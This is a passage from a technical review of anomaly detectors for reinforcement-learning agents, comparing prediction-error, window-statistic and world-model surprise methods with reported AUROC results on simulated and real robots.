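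Image features that help a policy cope with visual changes can make those changes harder to detect. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that DreamerV3 agents with frozen pretrained features continued to perform well under severe visual changes, while the performance of agents with fully fine-tuned features collapsed. If the frozen features did so well because they changed little when the images changed, a detector using them would have had little to measure.

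Detailed features can still fail to reveal that an object is missing. *Flownomaly* (2026), a detector for industrial inspection, compares small patches of an image with patches from normal examples. When a component was missing from a circuit board, the detector marked nothing, because the bare board underneath looked like bare board elsewhere. Similarly, if a car is missing from a driving scene, the road in its place looks like any other road. To detect missing objects, a detector needs to represent where things belong in the whole scene.

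### Different representations on the same anomalies

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, compared several detectors on real robot recordings. The first set of recordings covers ten household and industrial tasks that people performed by remote control, and the second shows a learned policy soldering. The detectors in the table did not access the policy. The paper's own detector uses a pretrained network, either ResNet-18 or DINOv2, to compute features for each patch of an image, then compares them with the mean and spread of patches from nominal runs. It allows patches to move around the image, though this has a drawback.

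| Detector | AUROC, ten tasks | AUROC, soldering |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained patch features | 0.705 | 0.867 |
| Normalizing flow, distance from centre | 0.652 | 0.826 |
| Normalizing flow, likelihood | 0.583 | 0.762 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.499 | 0.811 |

Patch features performed best in both tests. The autoencoder was no better than chance on the ten tasks but beat one of the flow methods on soldering, so a good result on one set of anomalies is weak evidence that a detector will do well on another. The detectors also compute their scores differently, so we cannot use the table to isolate the effect of the representation.

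Ward and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison. Human operators controlled a two-armed robot handling cables, and the detectors read camera images and joint positions. An autoencoder's reconstruction error caught 45.8% of failed runs, while distance to the nearest stored autoencoder latent caught 55.2%. Both correctly accepted about 81% of normal runs. A normalizing flow fitted to latents caught 91.3% of failures and accepted 86.8% of normal runs, so how a detector uses latents can matter more than whether it uses them. There were only 16 test runs, nine of them failures.

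Hristov and colleagues tested what information the features contain by training simple classifiers on features of short videos showing possible and impossible events, such as an object passing through a wall. Classifiers using features from V-JEPA2, which learns by predicting latents, told the two apart with 57.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was 49.2% with features from VideoMAE2, which learns by rebuilding hidden pixels, and 50.0% with basic colour and motion statistics. All three did far better at identifying which of four visual styles a video had, with accuracies of 97.7%, 95.3% and 79.1% respectively. The classifiers for impossible events were trained on labelled examples of them, which a detector fitted to nominal data would not have.

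### Ordinary images at the wrong moment

Some anomalies leave every individual image looking normal. If a communication fault delays the camera feed, each frame is a genuine view from a few steps earlier, which Mittag and colleagues note can look plausible on its own. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a robot that must press buttons in a particular order. Their detector compares each frame with every moment of the nominal runs and keeps the best match, so it handles fast and slow runs but is insensitive to order.

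The door-handle detector has the same limitation. If its camera froze on a frame already in the nominal reference, the distance to the nearest neighbour would be zero at every step, even though the arm kept moving. Playing a normal recording backwards would not change any frame's score.

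## Judging observations in sequence

If every frame from the drone's camera arrives half a second late, no single frame reveals the fault. *OOD-RL-Bench* includes this kind of delay, replacing each observation after the onset with one from up to ten steps earlier. When Mittag and colleagues tested it on their randomly projected Breakout images, the Mahalanobis distance and an autoencoder both had an AUROC of 0.482, slightly worse than guessing. To detect the delay, a detector has to compare each frame with earlier frames and with the commands given to the drone.

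### Why order matters

Frames taken a fraction of a second apart are strongly correlated, and a single frame doesn't show how they normally change. In *CODiT* (2022), two earlier detectors that score each frame separately with an autoencoder did poorly when the camera froze on one image, a fault that a detector could catch by comparing just two frames.

Whether a frame is anomalous also depends on the frames before it. Haider and colleagues found an example in simulated control tasks where the robot moves quickly to a stable position and then stays there. The opening movement is only a small part of each run, so methods that look for rare states gave it higher anomaly scores than the real faults that came later. Several of these methods had an AUROC below 0.5.

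Detecting some anomalies also requires knowing the agent's actions. After a command to descend, the pad should grow in the frame. If the video feed is half a second late, the pad grows half a second after it should. Once the delay has set in, every pair of successive frames looks normal, so the fault can be detected only by comparing the video with the commands.

An agent's reaction to a fault changes what it sees next. A drone steering by old images corrects too late and may start to swing from side to side, which produces views it never saw in training. Danesh and Fern note that sensor faults can alter a controller's behaviour and therefore the rest of the run. A good policy can also hide a fault. In the pole-balancing task used by Haider and colleagues, the policy countered even strong disturbances, so the cart stayed in familiar states and most detectors that ignored the policy's actions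 missed the problem.

For this reason, *OOD-RL-Bench* applies motor and dynamics faults while the policy is running. But it adds delays to recordings after they are finished, so the policy never acts on late observations. Its delay results therefore don't include the swinging, which might be the easiest part to detect.

### Predicting the next observation

One way to use history is to predict the next observation and measure the error. The detector by Danesh and Fern, the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), has a separate network for each number in the observation. Each network reads the earlier observations in order and keeps a memory of them, but it does not read actions. It learns the whole range of likely next values instead of a single best guess, so the detector can draw random samples from that range. With five networks per number and eight samples from each, the anomaly score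 is the average distance between the 40 predictions and the observation that arrives:

Aₜ = (1/40) Σⱼ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ(j)‖₁

The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences over all the numbers in the observation.

The tests covered seven simulated tasks and used state vectors of 4 to 28 numbers, with no images or information from inside the policy. Memory improved detection, since replacing it with a fixed window of recent observations lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78 on Acrobot, a two-part pendulum, and from 0.87 to 0.80 on a four-legged robot. The researchers also had RIQN predict 10 or 20 steps ahead by feeding its own predictions back in. This made slow sensor drift easier to detect, because it had time to build up, but made dead sensors harder to detect. Predicting 20 steps ahead also means waiting 20 steps to check the prediction.

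RIQN's main weakness was false alarms, which it raised on 7% to 17% of normal steps. It was also worse at detecting dynamics anomalies (AUROC 0.78 to 0.87) than sensory anomalies (AUROC above 0.97 in six of the seven tasks). The missing actions may partly explain this, since a change in the world is hard to tell apart from a change in the policy's actions. Haider and colleagues later tried and failed to reproduce the published results.

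Their own detector, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), reads the previous state and the action. Five networks each predict a mean and a variance for every number in the next state. The detector draws 200 samples from each network and keeps the smallest error among the 1,000:

Aₜ = min over b, k of (1/n) Σᵢ (ŝᵢ(b,k) − sᵢ)²

Here s is the state that arrives at step t, n is the number of values it contains, b identifies the network and k identifies the sample. Because the score is a minimum, one good prediction makes a step count as normal, which suits situations where the same action can have several outcomes. With enough samples, one would land close to any state, even an anomalous one, but the team did not have this problem with 200 samples per network.

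They also tried scoring observations by the spread of the predictions, ignoring the state that actually arrived. On Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for a target, this lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.48. They suspect the networks often make the same wrong prediction with the same confidence.

PEDM uses only the previous step to judge each observation. This is enough when the state vector includes speeds as well as positions, and Haider and colleagues tested it only on such tasks. Slow faults are harder to detect this way because each step is almost normal. PEDM's AUROC for sensor drift in the pole-balancing task was 0.57.

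### Summarizing a window of observations

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* argues that one-step prediction errors are unsuitable for detecting persistent faults. A smudged lens distorts every reading in the same way, so the change from one reading to the next looks nearly normal. The paper's detector, DEXTER, analyzes the last ten observations without making predictions. It treats each number in the state vector as a separate time series and computes hundreds of statistics for each series, such as the number of peaks, the correlation between successive values and the strength of different frequencies.

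An isolation forest then scores each series using a collection of decision trees that split the nominal data at random points. An unusual series tends to end up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. DEXTER averages the scores of all the series to get its anomaly score, which uses neither actions nor policy internals.

To test the argument, Nasvytis and colleagues trained policies with random noise always present in the state vector. When the anomaly began, they kept the noise equally strong but made each value depend on an earlier one. In the simplest test, the observation was a single number of pure noise. When each value depended on the one before it, DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.89 and PEDM 0.51. PEDM usually did better on severe ordinary faults, such as a strong push, and the team suggests running both detectors together. DEXTER's statistics change little until its window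 contains several abnormal readings. It also processes each number separately, so it can miss a fault that shows only in the relation between two sensors.

Aljaafari and colleagues kept DEXTER's forests and its window of ten observations but replaced the hundreds of statistics with two. The first is the mean of the window. The second measures how close the latest value is to the other nine:

k = s · exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σᵢ (x_last − xᵢ)²

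They set s to 1.5 and chose σ using 100 extra episodes, a tuning step that DEXTER does not need. They called the resulting detector DEEDEE. Neither of its statistics depends on the order of the first nine values, yet it can still detect correlated noise. The team has no firm explanation for this. A likely reason is that correlated noise stays on one side of zero for longer, which shifts the mean and keeps the latest value close to its neighbours.

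They compared the detectors on Cartpole (balancing a pole), Reacher, and Pusher (pushing an object with an arm). All three provide state vectors, not images. Each detector was trained on 45 episodes and tested on 100. The table averages the paper's AUROC scores over noise levels or types of fault.

| Anomaly | Task | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in the observation | Cartpole | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
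| Correlated noise in the observation | Reacher | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Correlated noise in the true state | Cartpole | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Correlated noise in the true state | Reacher | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Minor faults in body or actions | Pusher | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Severe faults in body or actions | Pusher | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Minor faults in body or actions | Reacher | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
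| Severe faults in body or actions | Reacher | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

DEEDEE did best on correlated noise. It also trained much faster, taking about 2 seconds on Pusher, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. Aljaafari and colleagues write that it beat PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy observations, but in their reported results PEDM scored higher in one of them, 0.87 to 0.82.

Oddly, DEEDEE's scores for the ordinary faults also hardly depend on the size of the fault. Its AUROC on the Reacher arm, for instance, was 0.65 for both a strong and a weak outside force, while PEDM's fell from 0.98 for the strong force to 0.74 for the weak one. Most of the minor faults change a setting by only 1%, too little to affect the policy's performance. In these tests, the normal steps all came before the fault began and the anomalous ones after it, so part of DEEDEE's score may reflect how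 readings change over the course of any run.

### Predicting forwards and backwards

A large prediction error can mean that something is wrong, or just that the moment was hard to predict, such as when a foot hits the ground. Mittag and colleagues proposed action-conditioned transition irreversibility (ACTI) to separate the two. It draws on physics, where researchers compare the probability of a process with that of its reverse. ACTI trains one model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict the current state from the next state and the same action. If a moment is simply hard to predict, both models should do badly, and subtracting one result from the other should cancel the difficulty.

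The score takes three steps. First, each model's typical errors provide a Gaussian distribution, which turns its prediction into a probability density, q_f for the forward model and q_r for the reverse one. The difference between the log densities is

iₜ = log q_f(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q_r(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ, aₜ₋₁)

Second, ACTI compares this with the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of the same quantity at the same time step in normal runs:

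zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

Third, it averages z over the last 20 steps to give the anomaly score. The second step needs the absolute value because an anomaly can raise or lower the difference. On Breakout with medium-strength anomalies, the AUROC was 0.922 with the absolute value and 0.491 with the raw difference.

ACTI uses the command that the policy issued, which can differ from what the motors did. This helps reveal a stuck motor, because the log shows a command to go left while the state moves right. A log of the motor's actual movements would show no such conflict from one step to the next.

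The team compared ACTI with 14 other detectors in six environments. Five of these use state vectors of 6 to 45 numbers, and the sixth, MinAtar Breakout, uses 10 by 10 image grids, again projected to 128 numbers. None of the detectors used policy internals or an agent's world model. For each environment, the team trained ten policies and repeated the whole procedure for each one. The repetition matters because a detector that works with one policy may be responding to that policy's habits. The team used 30 normal episodes to fit the detectors, 20 to measure the normal values at each time step, 20 to set thresholds and 20 for testing.

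The main test used four anomalies: noise, missing values, a sudden shift in all the readings, and a stuck control. The team set the anomalies' strength without looking at any detector's results. They compared the score at each anomalous step with the score at the same time step of a matching normal run, so a detector gets no credit for a score that drifts during every run. These are the average AUROCs on Breakout, with delayed observations shown separately. DEXTER+C is a version of DEXTER that accumulates its scores over time.

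| Detector | Reads actions | Main anomalies | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Yes | 0.909 | 0.680 |
| ACTI without actions | No | 0.908 | 0.662 |
| Simple window statistics | No | 0.879 | 0.515 |
| DEXTER | No | 0.838 | 0.639 |
| Plain forward prediction error | Yes | 0.821 | 0.493 |
| PEDM | Yes | 0.805 | 0.540 |
| DEXTER+C | No | 0.791 | 0.720 |

Averaged over all six environments, ACTI also had the highest AUROC, 0.958 against 0.917 for PEDM. A version that dropped the backward model but kept the forward model, the comparison by time step and the averaging had an AUROC that was not significantly different, and it raised its alarms about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this version. They suggest that the comparison with normal runs may already remove most of the difficulty that the backward model was supposed to cancel.

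Averaging scores over 20 steps gave the largest measured gain, adding 0.040 to the AUROC at medium strength. Comparing each score with those from the same time step in normal runs added 0.009. This comparison assumes that step 300, for example, falls at about the same stage of the task in every run, which would be a poor assumption for a drone whose landings vary in length.

Including the actions raised AUROC by only 0.010 on average. The policies nearly always choose the same action in the same state, so the action adds little information beyond the state. As theory predicts, actions helped more with delayed observations, at least in LunarLander, a landing game with a state vector of eight numbers. There, ACTI's AUROC for delayed observations was about 0.68 with actions and 0.517 without them, and PEDM did best with 0.733. On Breakout, removing the actions made little difference even for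 delay. Delayed observations should look ordinary without the actions, so it is unclear what the version without actions was detecting there.

### From state vectors to camera images

Most of this evidence comes from state vectors, in which each number keeps its meaning. The third number might always be the angle of the elbow, so its history is worth modelling by itself. But a pixel can show road, then a passing car, then road again, and the car's movement is spread over the histories of many pixels. RIQN, DEXTER and DEEDEE model each number separately, so on raw images they would not capture movement from one pixel to another.

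Averaging the scores makes this worse, and Aljaafari and colleagues warn that it may dilute the signal when there are many dimensions. The missing car in the earlier example affected 75 of an image's 12,288 numbers. An isolation forest's score lies between 0 and 1, so even if all 75 scores rose from 0 to 1, the average would rise by only 0.006.

Computation is another obstacle. RIQN would need 61,440 networks for the same small image, five for each number. Mittag and colleagues found that DEXTER took about 4 milliseconds per step with 8 numbers per observation and 117 milliseconds with 128. If the time kept growing in proportion, one 64 by 64 colour frame would take about 11 seconds. DEEDEE's two statistics and ACTI's small networks need much less computation, but ACTI also estimates a covariance matrix, which becomes unmanageable for raw pixels.

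PEDM predicts all the numbers together, but its error weights them equally, and in an image most of them belong to the background. Grass moving in the wind in ways the model can't predict can easily produce a larger error than a missing car. PEDM also samples each number independently. That may be adequate for joint angles, but a sampled image would be speckled, and no sample would show a whole car that had turned either left or right. A model that predicts from only the previous observation would also need several frames stacked together to capture speed, as in the Breakout test.

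Breakout is an easy image test because almost everything that changes in its grids matters to the game. The grids mark the paddle, the ball and its trail, and the bricks, with no scenery, shadows or texture. The same random projection would mix the moving grass in the drone's camera images into all 128 numbers along with the pad.

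## Comparing a world model's expectation with what arrives

A world model can predict in a latent space to avoid predicting fine visual detail, such as the motion of every blade of grass. The best-tested detectors of this kind use a Dreamer agent's own world model, so they are not agent-agnostic.

### Surprise

The gap between a world model's prior and posterior shows how much the new image changed its estimate of the latent. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior q has moved from the prior p:

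KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q(z) log(q(z) / p(z))

The sum runs over the possible values of the latent z. It is zero when the two estimates agree and grows when a value that was unlikely under the prior becomes likely under the posterior. Zollicoffer and colleagues call this quantity surprise, a term from research on human attention. They used DreamerV2, whose latent has 32 variables with 32 possible values each. A frame's surprise is the sum over all 32 variables.

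Dreamer's training penalizes surprise, so surprise should be low in normal operation. But in DreamerV3 the penalty is max(1, KL), so training stops reducing surprise once the KL falls below 1. Surprise can therefore stay above zero on normal frames, even in a trained agent.

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) found that surprise rose with the strength of noise injected into the sensor data of DreamerV3 agents. They tested the agents in CARLA, a driving simulator, and Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. They then gave each agent several views of the scene and had it use whichever combination produced the least surprise. This worked well for glare, because the overexposed views stood out consistently. But when the faulty views were delayed, driving scores fell almost steadily as the delay grew.

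An alarm based on surprise still needs a threshold. Nominal data alone can be enough to choose one, although Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that the choice requires some idea of the anomalies to come. A better objection to a fixed threshold is that it stays the same whether a moment is easy or hard to predict. The team instead computes a new threshold from the world model at every step.

### Deriving the bound

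The method runs the same world model with parts of its input missing. To remove the history, it replaces the summary h with h₀, the empty summary that the model uses when it has no past. This gives two more estimates of the latent:

- **Empty-history prior**, p(z | h₀): the estimate with neither history nor image.
- **Image-only estimate**, p(z | h₀, x): the estimate from the current image alone.

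The derivation begins by asking how much the image helps when there is no history. Let q stand for the full posterior, p(z | h, x), and let H(q, p) = −Σ q(z) log p(z) be the cross-entropy, which is low when p gives high probability to the values that q favours. The benefit of the image is then

H(q, p(z | h₀)) − H(q, p(z | h₀, x)).

A cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of q. That entropy appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves

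B = KL[q ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[q ‖ p(z | h₀, x)].

The divergence from the empty-history prior measures what the history and the image contribute together. The divergence from the image-only estimate measures what is missing when the model has the image but no history. Subtracting one from the other leaves a measure of what the image contributes by itself. The detector flags a step when surprise exceeds this amount:

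KL[q ‖ p(z | h)] > B.

A normal image should add less information to a model that has the history than to one that does not. If the history h is empty, the two sides are equal because neither model has any history to use.

Suppose the drone's latent can take only two values, "pad in the centre" and "pad near the edge". The table lists their probabilities in that order, and the divergences use natural logarithms.

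| | Normal step | Pad jumps to the edge | Image and history conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | (0.85, 0.15) | (0.85, 0.15) | (0.85, 0.15) |
| Posterior | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Empty-history prior | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Image-only estimate | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Surprise | 0.011 | 1.399 | 0.011 |
| Posterior vs empty-history prior | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
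| Posterior vs image-only estimate | 0.037 | 0.037 | 1.146 |
| Bound B | 0.331 | 0.331 | −0.778 |
| Flagged | No | Yes | Yes |

On the normal step, the model already expects the pad to be in the centre based on the history, so the image changes its prediction little. When the pad jumps to the edge, the bound stays at 0.331 but surprise rises to 1.399. A fixed threshold on surprise could also catch this jump.

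A detector that used only surprise would miss the conflict in the last column, where surprise is as low as on the normal step. The image alone points to the edge, but the history outweighs it and the posterior stays on the centre. The bound is negative on this step, and a KL divergence can never be negative, so a detector that compares surprise with the bound always flags such a step. This could reveal a corrupted image that the history has outweighed, but it could also cause a false alarm when a normal image is easy to misread out of context.

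### What the derivation guarantees

The algebra that turns cross-entropies into KL divergences is exact, but it does not imply that surprise stays below B, the benefit of the image, in normal operation. Zollicoffer and colleagues reason that training makes surprise small, so it should end up below B. In their appendix, they assume perfect training, with zero surprise and a model that matches the true probabilities. Even then, they show only that the inequality holds when B is non-negative, not that B is non-negative on every normal image.

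They describe the bound as a useful approximation "rather than a strict mathematical guarantee". KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route, so the bound can fail even when nothing novel has appeared. The derivation therefore doesn't guarantee any limit on false alarms or missed anomalies.

If an image carries no information by itself, its image-only estimate equals the empty-history prior, so B is zero and any surprise sets off the alarm. This is useful if something has blocked the camera, but less useful if the drone is flying over a plain grey roof.

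The case for the bound is thus empirical. When the team tracked it during training in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, surprise was above the bound at first, so the detector would have flagged every new observation. As the model learned to use the history, the average bound rose above the average surprise and stayed there. The average bound was also above the average surprise at the end of training in the nominal Atari games.

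### Tests on MiniGrid, Atari and simulated robots

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in MiniGrid, in four Atari games and on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots. On the control tasks, the agents received images instead of the usual state vectors. The researchers then froze each agent and changed its environment, for example by making the cars in the game Freeway invisible or lengthening a robot's leg. According to the main text, they recorded 300 episodes in each changed environment, though the appendix gives 50,000 steps.

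The team compared the bound with two detectors: RIQN, a recurrent predictor by Danesh and Fern that uses no part of the agent, and PP-Mare, a simpler detector of their own that uses the agent's world model. PP-Mare decodes the prior and the posterior into two images and raises an alarm when the average absolute difference between their pixels exceeds a threshold λ. The team tuned RIQN and PP-Mare for each environment to improve their results, unlike the bound, which has no settings to tune.

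In the unchanged environments, the bound had a false positive rate of 1% or less on every task. PP-Mare's rate was 3% in MiniGrid, 4% in Boxing and 1% or less in the other Atari games. RIQN's rate was 52% in MiniGrid, between 17% and 43% in the Atari games, and between about 5% and 68% on the control tasks.

The next table gives selected results from the changed environments. The delay is the average number of steps from when the change first became observable to the alarm.

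| Change | AUROC, surprise | AUROC, PP-Mare | AUROC, RIQN | Delay, bound | Delay, PP-Mare | Delay, RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: agent teleported | 0.992 | 0.959 | 0.950 | ≤ 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.29 |
| MiniGrid: lava around the goal | 0.732 | 0.765 | 0.760 | 0.11 | 0.17 | ≤ 0.01 |
| Boxing: fighters swap places | ≥ 0.99 | 0.915 | 0.380 | ≤ 0.01 | 6.30 | 509.3 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 0.708 | 0.605 | 0.505 | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 |
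| Seaquest: gravity grows | 0.949 | 0.882 | 0.390 | 45.8 | 24.1 | 157.3 |
| Walker: mild image noise | 0.573 | 0.407 | 0.883 | 17.6 | 50.9 | 2.73 |
| Walker: much more friction | ≥ 0.99 | 0.962 | 0.722 | 5.93 | 1.98 | 13.6 |
| Quadruped: slightly more joint damping | 0.512 | 0.448 | 0.426 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 94.3 |
| Quadruped: much more joint damping | 0.507 | 0.415 | 0.489 | 112.9 | 52.9 | 103.0 |

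For the world-model method, the team computed AUROC from surprise alone, the left-hand side of the inequality, but took the delays and false positive rates from the full rule, which compares surprise with the bound, B. The AUROC figures therefore support using surprise as an anomaly score, but they don't show how much the bound adds. Ranking the steps by surprise minus B would have tested that.

Surprise, used as a score, had the highest AUROC, or tied for it, in all 12 Atari tests, 4 of the 5 MiniGrid tests and 16 of the 24 control tests. It was consistently weak on mild image noise, where RIQN had a higher AUROC on all four robots. This may be because the agent's encoder filters out mild noise, which would help the agent but hide the fault from the detector.

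Disabling one of the boxer's arms was also hard to detect. Even when counted from the agent's first attempt to use the arm, the bound took an average of 53 steps to raise an alarm. This may be because a missing punch changes only a small part of the image, and only when the agent tries to punch.

No detector reliably detected damping, a resistance to joint movement, on the quadruped. Surprise had an AUROC of about 0.51, barely better than guessing. The bound raised alarms only after 90 and 113 steps. A detector that flagged 1% of normal steps at random would take about 100 steps on average to raise an alarm, so these alarms may have had nothing to do with the damping. Part of the problem may be that the world model's history, h, includes the slowness after a few slow strides, and the prior may then start to predict more slow strides.

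RIQN's short delays on some control tasks can also be misleading. On the cart-and-pole task, its average delay was between 2 and 6 steps, but it flagged 68% of normal steps. A detector with that many false alarms will usually raise one soon after any change, even if it hasn't detected the change.

PP-Mare did poorly on heavy image noise, with an AUROC of 0.372 on the simulated humanoid, compared with at least 0.99 for surprise. PP-Mare compares two images produced by the decoder with each other, not with the camera image, and a decoder that was never trained to reproduce noise may leave it out of both. On smaller changes in movement, PP-Mare sometimes did better than surprise. For the milder increase in friction on the humanoid, its AUROC was 0.853, compared with 0.748 for surprise.

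The bound was about 500 times faster than RIQN on Atari and 1,300 times faster on the control tasks. It was about 11 times faster than PP-Mare, probably because it does not decode images.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also checked whether surprise was correlated with the policy's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about what to do. The correlation was weak at every stage of training, whether or not the bound flagged a novelty, so on these tasks surprise provided information that the policy's uncertainty did not. However, the policy determines which observations the world model is trained on, and a separate test with a fake goal showed that the detector can flag ordinary views that the agent had never had reason to seek out.

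### Transformer and diffusion models

The bound requires a model with a latent state, a prior, a posterior, and a history that can be emptied. Not every world model has all of these. The team tried two alternatives on Freeway.

IRIS is a world model built on a transformer, which uses earlier steps directly instead of keeping one running summary. The researchers imitated an empty history by switching off the cache where the transformer stores its past. They also had to measure the first divergence in B from the image-only estimate instead of the full posterior. The false positive rate stayed at 1% or less, but AUROC fell to between 0.681 and 0.876, compared with at least 0.985 for DreamerV2. The average delay rose from almost zero to between 3 and 13 steps. The researchers connect this to a known weakness of IRIS on Freeway, where its training data contain too few examples of some states.

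Diamond is a diffusion model, which produces the next image by gradually removing noise. It predicts images directly and has no latent distributions to compare, so the team used PP-Mare. The AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.988, with almost no delay. This is good evidence for comparing predicted and actual images on Freeway, where the background is simple and the cars are large, but it isn't evidence for the bound.

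### Predicting several steps and waiting

Surprise covers a single step, so like other one-step scores it may miss slow changes. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* uses a longer comparison. At each step, a trained DreamerV3 agent does the following:

1. It encodes the current observation and chooses an action.
2. Its world model predicts the next latent state, and the policy chooses an action for that predicted state.
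3. It repeats this until it has predicted 16 steps, then decodes each one into a predicted observation.
4. After 16 real steps have passed, the detector compares the predictions with the recorded observations.

With n = 16, the score is the average absolute error:

eₜ = (1/n) Σᵢ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|

The method needs more access than the KL bound because it runs the policy on imagined states. It also responds slowly because it scores each 16-step prediction only after the last step. When an anomaly begins, the prediction being scored covers 15 normal steps and one abnormal one. It takes another 15 steps for the detector to score the prediction made just before the onset, in which all 16 steps are abnormal.

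The paper's only image test used LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two markers. A sudden force pushed the craft up and to the right, but the world model had predicted that it would keep descending. A map of the pixel errors showed both the predicted and the actual path. As new images came in, the predictions moved back towards the craft's real position. Later the craft drifted so far to the right that it no longer appeared in the model's predicted image. This was a demonstration on one run, with no threshold, false alarm rate or detection rate. The researchers recommend using a better measure of image similarity than the difference between pixels.

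The other tests used state vectors. A 600-gram quadcopter flew around the corners of a one-metre square, first in simulation and then in reality, using its position, velocity, acceleration and rotation. In simulation, the error stayed below 0.25 until a sudden force pushed the drone, then rose above 0.5. In the real flight, the error again peaked clearly when a researcher hit the drone with a broomstick, although it fluctuated more beforehand. The real drone also climbed more slowly than the simulated one, so the prediction of its vertical speed was wrong throughout the flight.

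In a test with a simulated robot arm, a peak in prediction error was not enough to identify an anomaly. The arm had to pick up a ball and hold it at a target. While it held the ball still, the average error was about 0.4, and it rose to about 1.0 when the researchers tripled the elbow's gear ratio. But the error had already reached about 1.5 at the start of the run, while the arm was picking up the ball normally. Any single threshold low enough to catch the altered elbow would also have flagged the pick-up.

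Averaging the prediction error over all variables can hide a fault. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* reports a test in which socks were put on the rear wheels of a model car to reduce its grip. The car sometimes spun out and its reward fell by about 20%. The average prediction error hardly changed, but the error in one variable, the car's rate of turning, peaked clearly.

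### Predictions lose the obstacle

Predicting further ahead gives a slow fault more time to show, but the world model can also lose more information along the way. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in CARLA in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*. They trained a recurrent state-space model on 96,000 frames of expert driving, using 64 by 64 colour images and four numbers describing the car's motion and position in its lane. They also trained a small classifier to detect obstacles ahead from the latent state.

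The team then took 100 driving sequences with an obstacle and 100 without, and applied the classifier to the posterior at the moment the car met the obstacle. From the same state, they let the model predict up to 15 steps without new images and applied the classifier to each prediction. Separation in the table is the difference between the classifier's average raw outputs with and without an obstacle.

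| Latent state | AUROC for obstacle | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.851 | 4.89 |
| Predicted 1 step ahead | 0.788 | 3.59 |
| Predicted 5 steps ahead | 0.768 | 3.01 |
| Predicted 10 steps ahead | 0.742 | 2.54 |
| Predicted 15 steps ahead | 0.707 | 2.11 |

The separation fell by 57% over 15 steps, and nearly half of that drop came in the first step. Although Kwon and colleagues did not test anomaly detection, the result suggests two ways a multi-step detector could fail. If the predicted state no longer includes a car that is still on the road, the real image will differ from it on a normal drive. If a camera fault erases the car, the faulty image may match the prediction.

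The evidence is limited. It comes from one trained model, and the classifier was trained on posteriors, so it may work less well on predicted states. The team replies that a fixed mismatch would cause a single drop at the first step, not a steady decline. But predicted states could become less like posteriors the further ahead the model predicts, which could also produce a steady decline. The comparison also uses the posterior from the starting frame, so some of the decline could reflect real changes in the scene as the car moved.

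A detector might try to avoid the wait by measuring how uncertain the predictions are. Kwon and colleagues trained five networks to predict the next latent and tested whether their disagreement could reveal an obstacle. The AUROC was 0.52 one step ahead and 0.51 at 15 steps, so the planner could not use the disagreement to detect obstacles. The result is weaker evidence about anomalies, since an obstacle can look familiar.

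In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested uncertainty more directly on four simulated robots controlled from images, with five training runs for each. They started 50-step predictions from states where five networks disagreed most. The disagreement quickly fell to the level of familiar states, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The predictions seemed to drift back towards situations common in training. When a model of a similar robot used state vectors instead of images, its uncertainty stayed high as its predictions went wrong.

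This drift is a reason for a detector to wait for the real images. If the drone has a broken motor and the model confidently predicts a return to normal flight, the detector can recognize the fault from the prediction error but not from the model's confidence. However, errors also grew in predictions that started from familiar states, so normal scores will be higher at longer horizons.

### Training a separate world model from logs

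Training a separate world model on recorded images and executed actions makes the detector independent of the agent's internals. The detector no longer shares the errors of the agent's encoder or depends on latent states that change when the agent is retrained.

The separation also breaks an assumption behind the Dreamer-based methods. The two papers on multi-step prediction argue that a world model and a policy trained on the same experience should be unfamiliar with the same situations. Recordings of the finished agent contain none of its early mistakes, so a world model trained on them may flag a wobble that the policy learned to correct during training.

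Multi-step prediction needs a small change because an outside detector cannot query the policy for actions in imagined states. The detector can instead save its latent state, wait 16 steps and then predict from that state using the actions the agent took. This also removes differences between imagined and executed actions from the error. The KL bound needs a model with the right structure, such as a separate recurrent state-space model. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the bound only with the agent's own model, so its low false positive rate may not carry over to a separate one.

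Ward and colleagues trained a separate model for their detector, which uses neither the agent's policy nor any world model the agent has. The model is a transformer with about 570,000 trainable parameters that receives a short history of compressed images (latents), joint positions and actions. It predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the next latent. The team tried two scores, the prediction error and the average predicted standard deviation. The second is available before the next image arrives.

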